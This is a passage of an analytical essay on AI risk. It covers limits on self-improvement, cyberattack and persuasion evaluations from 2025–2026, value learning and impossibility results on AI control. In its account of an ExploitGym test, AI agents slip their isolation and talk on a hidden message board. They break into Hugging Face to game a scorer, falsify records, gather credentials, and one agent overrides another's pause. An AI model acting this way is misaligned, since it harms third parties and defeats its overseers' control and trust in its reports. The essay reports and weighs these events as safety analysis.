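Many of the most alarming scenarios depend on the accelerating self-improvement that I. J. Good described. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Naam's argument that this process would soon slow to a stop. Naam says that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.41 (the square root of 2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.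 Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would give it an equally intelligent successor with very little effort.

Naam later published a better model, which one of his readers, Paul Baumbart, had worked out in a spreadsheet. In this model, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a designer with intelligence 1 can build a machine with intelligence 2. If each machine can do design work in proportion to its intelligence, the generations go as follows.

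| Generation | Difficulty grows in proportion | Difficulty grows with the square | Difficulty grows exponentially (e^x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original designer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First machine | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second machine | 4 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Third machine | 8 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Fourth machine | 16 | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Limit | none | 4 | about 3.15 |

In the column for the square, for example, the first machine can do twice as much work as its designer, so it can build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, with an intelligence of 2.83. Naam concludes that a runaway is prevented by almost any difficulty that grows faster than in proportion to intelligence.

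His conclusion follows from the model, but the model keeps computing power fixed. With squared difficulty, a machine at the limit of 4 that obtained four times as many computers could design a successor at 8. With exponential difficulty, the same increase would raise the limit only from 3.15 to about 4.5. Computers cost money and take time to build, so even with squared difficulty, people might notice a machine acquiring them.

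A process that levels off can still reach a dangerous level first. Gwern compares it to a runaway train, which escapes its operators' control even though it doesn't accelerate forever. He also notes that humans have about 86 billion neurons and cats 760 million. Each extra neuron probably added less intelligence than the one before, but humans still took over the planet. In Naam's model, a machine at the limit of 4 would be four times as good at AI research as the people who started the process.

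*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post by a writer using the name Squark, goes further and conjectures that designing AGI from scratch is itself intractable. The post treats the task as a search for a program with a high score on an improved version of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It proposes that such programs are hard to produce in the following sense:

LK(x) = the smallest value of L(p) + log₂ T(p), over all programs p that output x

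Here x is the AGI's code, L(p) is the length of p in bits, and T(p) is the number of steps p takes to run. If the best p is 300 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, or about a million, x's score is 300 + 20 = 320. Someone with no clues who tried programs in order of this sum would need roughly 2^320 steps to find x. Squark guesses that the score rises steeply with intelligence, but admits to "handwaving" and offers no proof.

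One objection is that evolution produced human intelligence without such an enormous search. Squark replies that our existence may be a fluke. In an infinite universe, even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where it happened. So we can infer little about how hard the task was from evolution's success here. Other participants in the discussion answer that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are also quite intelligent. This suggests that evolution can produce considerable intelligence without extraordinary luck, though the last step to humans could still have been a fluke.

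Engineers also have clues to guide their search, which is a larger problem for the conjecture. A company that trains a model on text gives it a vast record of how people have solved problems. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that this kind of learning is intractable too, but their proof does not establish this for actual human data. Squark also accepts that the resources needed to design AGI could grow exponentially while human-level AGI remained feasible.

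Squark does not find the conjecture comforting, even if it is true. He or she expects governments to copy the brain instead and improve the parts that are easy to improve. Squark predicts that an authoritarian state would probably be the first to try and would build loyalty into the superhumans it made, leading to a worldwide dictatorship. Squark also says the argument does not apply to narrow AI, so it gives no protection against a system that only finds software flaws or designs pathogens.

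The difficulty of designing smarter AI could limit how fast AI improves. Lazygraduatestudent imagines that people take 50 years to build an AGI, which then needs another 100 years to double its own ability. That would give governments decades to respond. But nobody has shown that the difficulty grows so steeply just above human ability, and hardness results cannot show it because they describe what happens as problems grow without limit.

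### Rules that no learner can find

Cryptography also implies a limit on learning. A stream cipher turns a short secret key, of perhaps 256 bits, into a very long series of zeros and ones that looks random. Suppose a learner sees the first million bits and has to predict the next one. A short program containing the cipher and the right key could do this perfectly. But a fast learner that found this program, or even predicted noticeably better than chance, would have broken the cipher. So if secure stream ciphers exist, some simple rules are impossible to learn in practice, however much data the learner has. A one-time pad does not prove this, because its key is as long as the message and there is no short rule to find.

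Unlike the Ingenia theorem, this result concerns typical cases, since a good cipher is hard to predict for nearly every key. It is also less relevant to the danger from AI, because it applies to deliberately scrambled data. Photographs, diseases and human conversations contain much that can be learned without a secret key.

One participant in the discussion of *Computation complexity of AGI design* uses the cipher to criticise formal measures of intelligence. Because the series has a very short explanation, these measures treat it as something an intelligent machine should be able to predict, although probably no machine ever will. Squark replies that if an exam question is too hard for anyone to answer in the time allowed, everybody loses the same marks and the ranking stays the same. Similarly, problems that neither an AI nor people can solve give neither side an advantage, and the AI can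 still outperform people on the others.

The limit therefore rules out a learner that could find any simple rule from examples. It would slow self-improvement only if good AI designs were as hard to find as the key to a cipher. This seems unlikely, because engineers can change an AI system slightly, see whether it works better, and build on the change if it does, whereas a key with a single error produces nonsense and gives no sign that it is nearly right. Many attacks can also be developed step by step, because an attacker can use an unexpected crash as a clue about where to look next.

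### A somewhat better and much faster attacker

Adams thinks that anyone who proposes extreme measures against AI should support them with an argument at least as rigorous as those in complexity theory. That is reasonable to ask of people who say catastrophe is certain. But he has no such argument for safety either, and says he cannot directly turn the methods of cryptography into a way to make AI safe. To show that hard problems protect us, he would have to identify one that an attacker cannot avoid solving.

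*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity. He says they would only have to be smarter than us, with better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave us.

A small advantage can also accumulate. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Gwern gives a more extreme example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882 and that of Komodo, a leading program in 2016, was 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

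1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94 per game

If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Outside chess, the losing side can also change the rules, find allies or switch off the power. But neither calculation depends on the stronger side playing perfectly.

Software can also work quickly and in many copies at once. A thousand copies of an AI, each no more intelligent than a competent programmer but ten times as fast, would do in a day what would take one person more than 27 years. Lazygraduatestudent suggests thinking of a superintelligence as a very fast human instead of a god, for example one that is a million times faster. At that speed, a machine would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Gwern doubts that speed is the only difference, because a human is not just a fast chimpanzee, but even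 an AI that was only faster than us would be a formidable opponent.

Physical work would slow such an opponent down more than any limit from complexity theory. Thinking faster doesn't speed up the growth of bacteria or the construction of a chip factory. An attacker who needs many laboratory experiments would therefore gain much less from speed than one who can test each idea on a copy of the target's software.

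## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about danger without human-likeness?

The argument that a machine can be dangerous without being humanlike has so far depended on definitions and on what an attacker would need. By November 2026 there was also much evidence of what AI systems had done, in and outside tests. We can compare this evidence with studies of how closely learned systems resemble people to see whether harmful ability and human-likeness have occurred together.

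### Simulated attacks

The best-controlled evidence is about breaking into computer networks. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests new AI models, describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

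The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The model also took over a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker with a 30% success rate who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

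Real networks are harder to attack than the one in the institute's test. The institute told the models to attack and let them start from inside the network. Nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but cannot say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

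OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach it. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company released Astra two days later with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful use.

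### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test called ExploitGym in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

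OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, though it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that took part and more than 70,000 messages and files in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own programs on dozens of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

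METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the hidden data, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fake that part. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and according to OpenAI, the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so most of the trouble came from agents that could not do their assigned tasks and did not stop.

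Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and neither company found signs of malice. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report on the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it had behaved somewhat cautiously.

METR's account is the more independent of the two, but it has limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators state that they disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions.

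### Attacks by criminals

The agents at OpenAI were inside a company's test, but in November 2026 Google reported an attack in which criminals had used an AI system against real targets. According to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the system studied software updates, worked out which weaknesses they repaired, and attacked computers that might not have installed the updates yet. Google calls this the first attack it has observed in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without human intervention. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

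Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, adds that such tools are fast but leave plenty of evidence. A careful human intruder would avoid leaving this evidence, which gives defenders a chance to notice the attack, though not always in time. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

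The FBI warned about another tool in the same month. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI says criminals have used this freely available program since at least August to attack organisations around the world. The FBI also says it lets people with very little technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once.

Most reported attacks still involve people much more closely. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which criminals used AI or may have done so. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 partly on its own, and only assisted a human in the other 197, or 68%. The number of listed attacks rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, but the list includes only attacks that people noticed and reported, so part of the rise may come from people paying more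 attention.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a better test of the premise than hacking, because it seems to require an understanding of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

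To give the humans an advantage, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

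The AI won by writing far more, much faster. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders gave them false information.

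Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down and made it write messages as short as the debaters'. Its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, and participants rated it 7.5 points higher for human-likeness than the unrestricted version. The AI probably lost its lead because the restrictions cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, not because it seemed more human. The experiment shows that a machine can out-persuade experts by writing faster and at greater length than any human could.

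When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and typically spent 14 minutes on the conversation. Few voters would spend that long talking to a campaign's chatbot. A government trying to keep people obedient for decades would need much more than one conversation.

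### A trial in a laboratory

The evidence on biology is less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI. The others could also use the best language models of summer 2025, with some of the models' safety filters turned off. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

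The models made no detectable difference. With AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for these models and users.

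Laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that people pick up with their hands. This may partly explain the result, and someone who thinks that danger requires human-likeness might see it as support. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also made purely technical mistakes, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which they could avoid without behaving more like a person. The models did better when the work stayed on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The trial supports the view that physical work slows an attacker down, but its result may not hold for the much stronger models that companies released in 2026.

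### How humanlike are learned systems?

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to make a learned system behave like people. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Centaur* (2024), the preprint that introduced it, the model predicted the behaviour of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it generalised to experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or an entirely new topic.

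After *Nature* published the work on Centaur in 2025, the Stanford psychologist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model to do all these kinds of task "in a way that's just like a human subject". Olivia Guest, one of the researchers behind the Ingenia theorem, called prediction in this context "a red herring", because Centaur's builders had not used a theory of cognition and so its predictions revealed little about how the mind works.

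Pirolli (2025) makes a similar point in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that Centaur leads towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition", and notes that its creators had toned down their claims by the time of publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also objects to treating matching behaviour as a sign that the machine and the mind work the same way. These objections are serious if we want to explain the mind, but they matter less here because AI-by-Learning is also about behaviour alone.

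Other critics found that the behaviour itself was not humanlike. In one test, described by Neuroscience News, researchers replaced the task with the instruction "Choose Option A". Centaur kept giving the answers that would have been correct in the original experiment. Few people would make that mistake. It suggests that the model had learned patterns in the answers without following the question. The Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from humans', according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

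Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur can replace human participants in experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compared it with specialised psychological models on how well it predicted people's choices and how it behaved when making choices itself. Their verdict, as the title indicates, was negative. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more hopeful. AI agents built theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers then checked those theories against ten experiments with real people. They claim that such theories can generalise to humans.

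Centaur beats chance, but this does not refute the Ingenia theorem. Live Science gives its accuracy as up to 64%, while guessing between two options would be right half the time. But 160 experiments, each with a short list of permitted answers, cover a tiny part of human life, and van Rooij and Guest have already conceded that AI may mimic people on clearly bounded tasks. The "Option A" test supports their view that the likeness breaks down under closer examination. Centaur does show that real human behaviour contains patterns a machine can learn, as Guerzhoy argued in objecting to the proof.

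It is harder to say how humanlike the systems that carried out the attacks were, because these studies didn't measure it. The AI Security Institute notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard, so at least its mix of skills differs from a person's. The agents at OpenAI wrote in a very human style. When one found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", and the agents divided up the work and asked each other for help. Their persistence was less human, since a human tester who had spent days on an impossible task would probably have given up or told someone that the test was broken.

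### What this does to the argument

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were produced by machine learning. If they were not humanlike, AI can be dangerous without being humanlike. If they were, machine learning can produce humanlike AI. Either way, the argument that the proof should reassure us fails for this kind of harm, and we don't have to settle the dispute about Centaur to see this.

People who accept the theorem hold that today's systems are decoys, so they must accept that a decoy can break into a company. Van Rooij and colleagues can easily accept this, since they never claimed otherwise.

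The break-in was serious but nowhere near a catastrophe. None of the evidence properly tests the narrower premise that only a humanlike machine could keep control of humanity for years against people trying to stop it, because hardly any of it includes alert opponents. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the storage system in early July, which wiped the agents' message board, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. But the people in charge of the rebuild did not know how important the board was, so the agents were not overcoming deliberate resistance. After an alarm on 19 July led to an investigation, OpenAI began shutting down the test runs.

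### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all these results and still think they show more about people than about machines. People chose the targets in the criminal attacks and built the systems that carried them out. In the simulated attacks, testers gave the model its goal and its access. Even at Hugging Face, the agents exploited human carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

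| Evidence | Who supplied the goal | What stood in the way | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks | Testers | No active defenders | A government institute |
| Astra's Critical level | Testers | Well-protected software | The company that makes Astra |
| Hugging Face break-in | Testers, but nobody ordered the attack | Security teams that did not yet understand what was happening | OpenAI and outside investigators |
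| Automated criminal attack | Criminals | Real websites | Google |
| Persuasion | Researchers | Paid volunteers' existing opinions | University and government researchers |

Google and OpenAI both have an interest in what they report. Google sells protection against automated attacks and advertised it when announcing its findings. OpenAI benefits if people believe that its models are extraordinarily capable. That interest is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's figures for Astra, since the documents it published at launch include no outside confirmation of them. It is a weaker reason to doubt the break-in, because few companies would invent a crime by their own product, and Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

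The sceptic is right that criminals will go on choosing targets and companies will go on being careless. But if AI makes the results of human malice and mistakes much worse, it has made the world more dangerous, whoever deserves the blame. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, sees the break-in as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a prediction that the evidence doesn't establish, and other people who know the same facts could reasonably expect companies to learn from the break-in.

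The most complete statement of the sceptical view, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), came before these events. It examines the argument, which goes back to I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom, that self-improving machines could lead to human extinction. In the record of 2023 to 2025, El Louadi finds no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness that a machine has developed on its own, and no lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. (A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend.) He thinks talk of extinction mainly distracts people from surveillance and from the concentration of power in a few companies.

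The break-in at Hugging Face bears most directly on strategic awareness. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. Bostrom's argument that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones predicts this kind of behaviour. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments to others. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An agent that falsifies its records to fool a scorer doesn't fit El Louadi's explanation that language models' false statements are overconfident guesses, not deliberate deception.

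It would still be an exaggeration to call this a strategy for taking power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their actions look badly coordinated rather than carefully planned. They got in each other's way and misunderstood how the scorer worked. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

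Later evidence on misalignment partly supports El Louadi, who says engineers have been reducing such failures with ordinary methods. OpenAI built a test with the hardest ExploitGym tasks and some tempting targets that were out of bounds. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. If this result holds outside the test, OpenAI corrected the problem within weeks. But the company designed the test after studying this particular incident, and a model that avoids a known failure may still fail in a different way.

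The attacks are not evidence about self-improvement, because the agents were not redesigning themselves. The AI Security Institute's measurements are more relevant to El Louadi's claim that progress has been smooth, with no sign of acceleration. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models did better than that rate predicted. But El Louadi based his claim on a different quantity, the models' errors in training. The institute also does not know whether the faster pace will last. Higher spending could also speed up progress without any machine improving itself.

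El Louadi also argues that when something has failed to appear for sixty years, we should think it less likely to appear soon. This reasoning is sound if conditions stay roughly the same, but in AI they do not. Before April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, so a prediction based on the earlier failures would have been badly wrong.

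His classification does allow for what happened in July. It puts difficulties with alignment among the observable risks, which he says deserve immediate attention, and only the misalignment of a superintelligence among the speculative ones. A government that took his advice and dealt only with harms that had already occurred would now have to address AI agents that break into other companies without anyone telling them to.

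## If human judgement cannot be learned, is AI safer or more dangerous?

A machine can do harm without behaving like a human, but most plans for making machines safe require them to learn something about humans, such as what people value or would forbid, which engineers find hard to write down. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an AI system that played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Its engineers rewarded it for a high score, so instead of finishing the course it exploited a bug and collected points by crashing round in circles. Anyone watching would have known that the engineers didn't want this. If the Ingenia theorem is true of actual human behaviour, machines may be unable to learn that kind of judgement, and the proof would be a reason to worry.

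### From behaviour to approval

The theorem is about behaviour, not values, but approving of something is a kind of behaviour. Each situation can be a description of a plan, and each behaviour can be the answer "acceptable" or "not acceptable". A machine that learned to answer as people do would have a rough guide to what people approve of.

If no fast method can learn human behaviour, no fast method can learn human approval either, unless questions about approval are extremely rare. These questions make up a small part of life, and a proof that the whole of something is hard to learn doesn't usually show that each part is. In this case it nearly does, because AI-by-Learning only requires a machine to beat chance by a tiny margin. Suppose every situation offers two behaviours, only one of them humanlike, so that chance is 50%. Suppose also that 1% of situations are questions about approval,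 and that a machine learns to answer 90% of these as people would. If it behaves at random the rest of the time, its overall score is 0.99 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.504. That beats chance by 0.004, when a margin of 0.0001 may be enough.

This conclusion is hard to believe, because companies already train AI systems on human approval. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes the method as widely deployed, and it would be useless if machines could predict approval no better than a coin toss. A defender of the theorem could answer that the companies' questions are short and that the difficulty appears only as situations become more complex. But Guerzhoy's substitution argument is that the proof concerns arbitrary data, not human data in particular. This weakens the case that the theorem shows AI to be more dangerous as much as the case that it shows AI to be safer.

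Approval also differs from values, because people approve of plans they have misunderstood. A machine might therefore know what people want and still fail to predict what they will approve. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a description of someone's goals is usually much shorter than a description of everything the person does to achieve them. The aim of chess can be stated in a sentence, but a list of a player's choices in every possible position would be enormous. Values might therefore be easier to learn than behaviour.

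### What safety methods learn from people

Imitation is the method closest to AI-by-Learning. Engineers train a machine on examples of what people did, hoping it will be about as harmless as the people it copies. If the theorem holds for human behaviour, the machine will sooner or later stop behaving like them, and nobody will be able to count on it to be harmless in unfamiliar situations.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the system for answers that the second model rates highly. If the second model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, training may push the system towards unfamiliar answers that the model wrongly rates highly. The system would become very good at getting high ratings, but its answers might no longer be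 what people want.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, so that a machine can pursue those goals without copying people's mistakes. In a cooperative version, a human and a robot are both rewarded for achieving the human's goals, which the robot does not know at first. If the robot could not make sense of the human's behaviour, it could not infer the goals from it.

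A machine can also ask people what they want instead of predicting it. Nayebi recounts a result about the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once or wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. For a rational robot to leave the switch alone, it must be uncertain how good its action is and treat the human's decision as evidence. Suppose the robot gives its action a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the human decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth

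0.7 × 10 × q − 0.3 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 3

Waiting is therefore better if the human is right more than 70% of the time. The robot needs reason to trust the human's decision but doesn't have to predict it, so this safeguard could work even if the theorem were true. But the robot would have to keep asking, which is impractical when it works much faster than people or when they cannot understand its plans.

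### Rules that need little judgement

A safe system may need only a few constraints. A program can follow the rule "connect only to computers on this list" without having learned why people object to hacking. If OpenAI had managed to enforce such a rule in July 2026, its agents could not have broken into Hugging Face.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, agrees that following rules takes little computation, but argues that finding good rules is difficult and has to come first. This is manageable for a list of computers but much harder for a rule like "harm nobody", because a surgeon may help a patient by cutting them open, and a friend who offers only praise may not be helping. The more varied a machine's work is, the more exceptions its rules will need. Simple constraints therefore suit specialised systems best. This is useful because the theorem gives us no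 protection against a system that specialises in something dangerous.

### Preferences and irrationality

Even a machine that had learned human behaviour perfectly might not know what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a machine already knows a person's policy, π, which is what the person does in every situation. They describe the person with two further things that the machine cannot see. The reward function, R, states how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns these wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy:

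p(R) = π

The machine has to recover p and R from π, but many different pairs produce the same policy. Suppose a man keeps losing at chess. He may want to win but be bad at it, or want to lose and be good at it. He may want to make exactly the moves he makes, in which case he is perfectly rational. Or he may want nothing and move out of habit. Watching more games will not help, because all four explanations predict the same moves.

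Scientists often handle this kind of problem with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They show that the last two kinds of explanation, in which the person wants whatever he does or wants nothing, are about as simple as any explanation can be. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A machine therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether people want something or its opposite.

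These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a full account of someone's irrationality would have to include odd details, such as the effect found in one experiment, where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and may change their minds.

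Unlike intractability, this obstacle would remain even with more computing power, but it is easier to get around. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", since engineers can add what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. For example, engineers might assume that people who say they want to win usually mean it. Humans must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is making a mistake. The result rules out learning values from observation alone, but not imitation, because a machine can copy the chess player without knowing why he loses.

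### How much computation ethics requires

Stenseke asks how hard it would be for a machine to follow each of the main ethical theories. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, quickly becomes unmanageable. If a machine can perform any combination of 30 actions, it has about a billion combinations to compare. If it performs all 30 and the order matters, it has about 2.7 × 10^32 orders to compare.

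Virtue ethics emphasises good character, which people develop through experience, so Stenseke treats it as a problem of learning. Suppose a machine has to choose one rule from a set of |H| possible rules, one of which is exactly right. The number of random examples it needs is about

(1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the share of cases in which its rule may be wrong, and δ is the probability that the learning fails. With 2^1000 possible rules, ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.01, about 14,000 examples are enough. Each example could be a description of an action that people have labelled "courageous" or "not courageous". That is surprisingly few, but the formula leaves out the work of finding a rule that fits the examples. This search can be intractable, and it is also the hard part in the Ingenia theorem.

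Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that even approximate solutions are often intractable. Stenseke suggests that the same limits apply to human morality, and that we should revise any moral theory that demands more computation than its followers can manage. Stenseke also acknowledges that such hardness results may have little practical relevance, because machine learning keeps achieving things that looked impossible ten years earlier. In Stenseke's view, the real problem for machines that learn morality is how to justify the moral assumptions that engineers build into them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leads to the same problem.

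### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi studies what happens when people and machines communicate. Each starts with its own beliefs about which of D possible states a task is in. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimates of how good the outcome will be, and revise their beliefs after each one. They count as agreeing if their estimates differ by at most ε with a probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that for one human, one machine and one task, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

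D + 1/(ε²δ²)

If we ignore constant factors and set ε and δ at 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first term is far larger, because a task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible states. If the human and the machine started with the same beliefs, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson shows that about 1/(δε²), or 1,000, messages would be enough, however many states there were. In this model, the enormous number of messages comes from the difference in their starting beliefs.

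Nayebi assumes that both sides are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and want to agree, so real conversations should be harder. With limited computing power and noisy messages, the work needed to agree in the model grows exponentially with the number of states. But the formula gives a number of messages that is always enough, and fewer may do. Nayebi's separate lower bound shows that no method can avoid this work when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially. People who work together rarely consider every possible state. Nayebi also looks for conditions under which agreement is more feasible.

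Even agreement would not guarantee safety. The definition is symmetric, so a machine can satisfy it by persuading a human to accept its view as well as by adopting the human's. Persuasion matters here because AI systems have already changed people's opinions more than elite debaters could.

### Limits on control

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects many theorems and conjectures about what AI cannot do or what people cannot do with it. Several concern ethics and control.

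| Entry | What it rules out | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability of robot ethics | A method that can check whether any robot program will behave ethically and legally | People may still be able to check particular programs |
| Intractability of bottom-up ethics | A fast way for machines to work out ethics from experience | Approximate solutions may be good enough |
| Unsolvability of reward corruption | Always learning the right goal from rewards that may be wrong | Simplifying assumptions and enough cross-checking can avoid the problem |
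| Uncontainability | Always recognising in advance that a superintelligence intends harm | Some harmful intentions may still be recognisable |
| Uncontrollability | Perfect control through literal orders | The proof relies on self-referential paradoxes |

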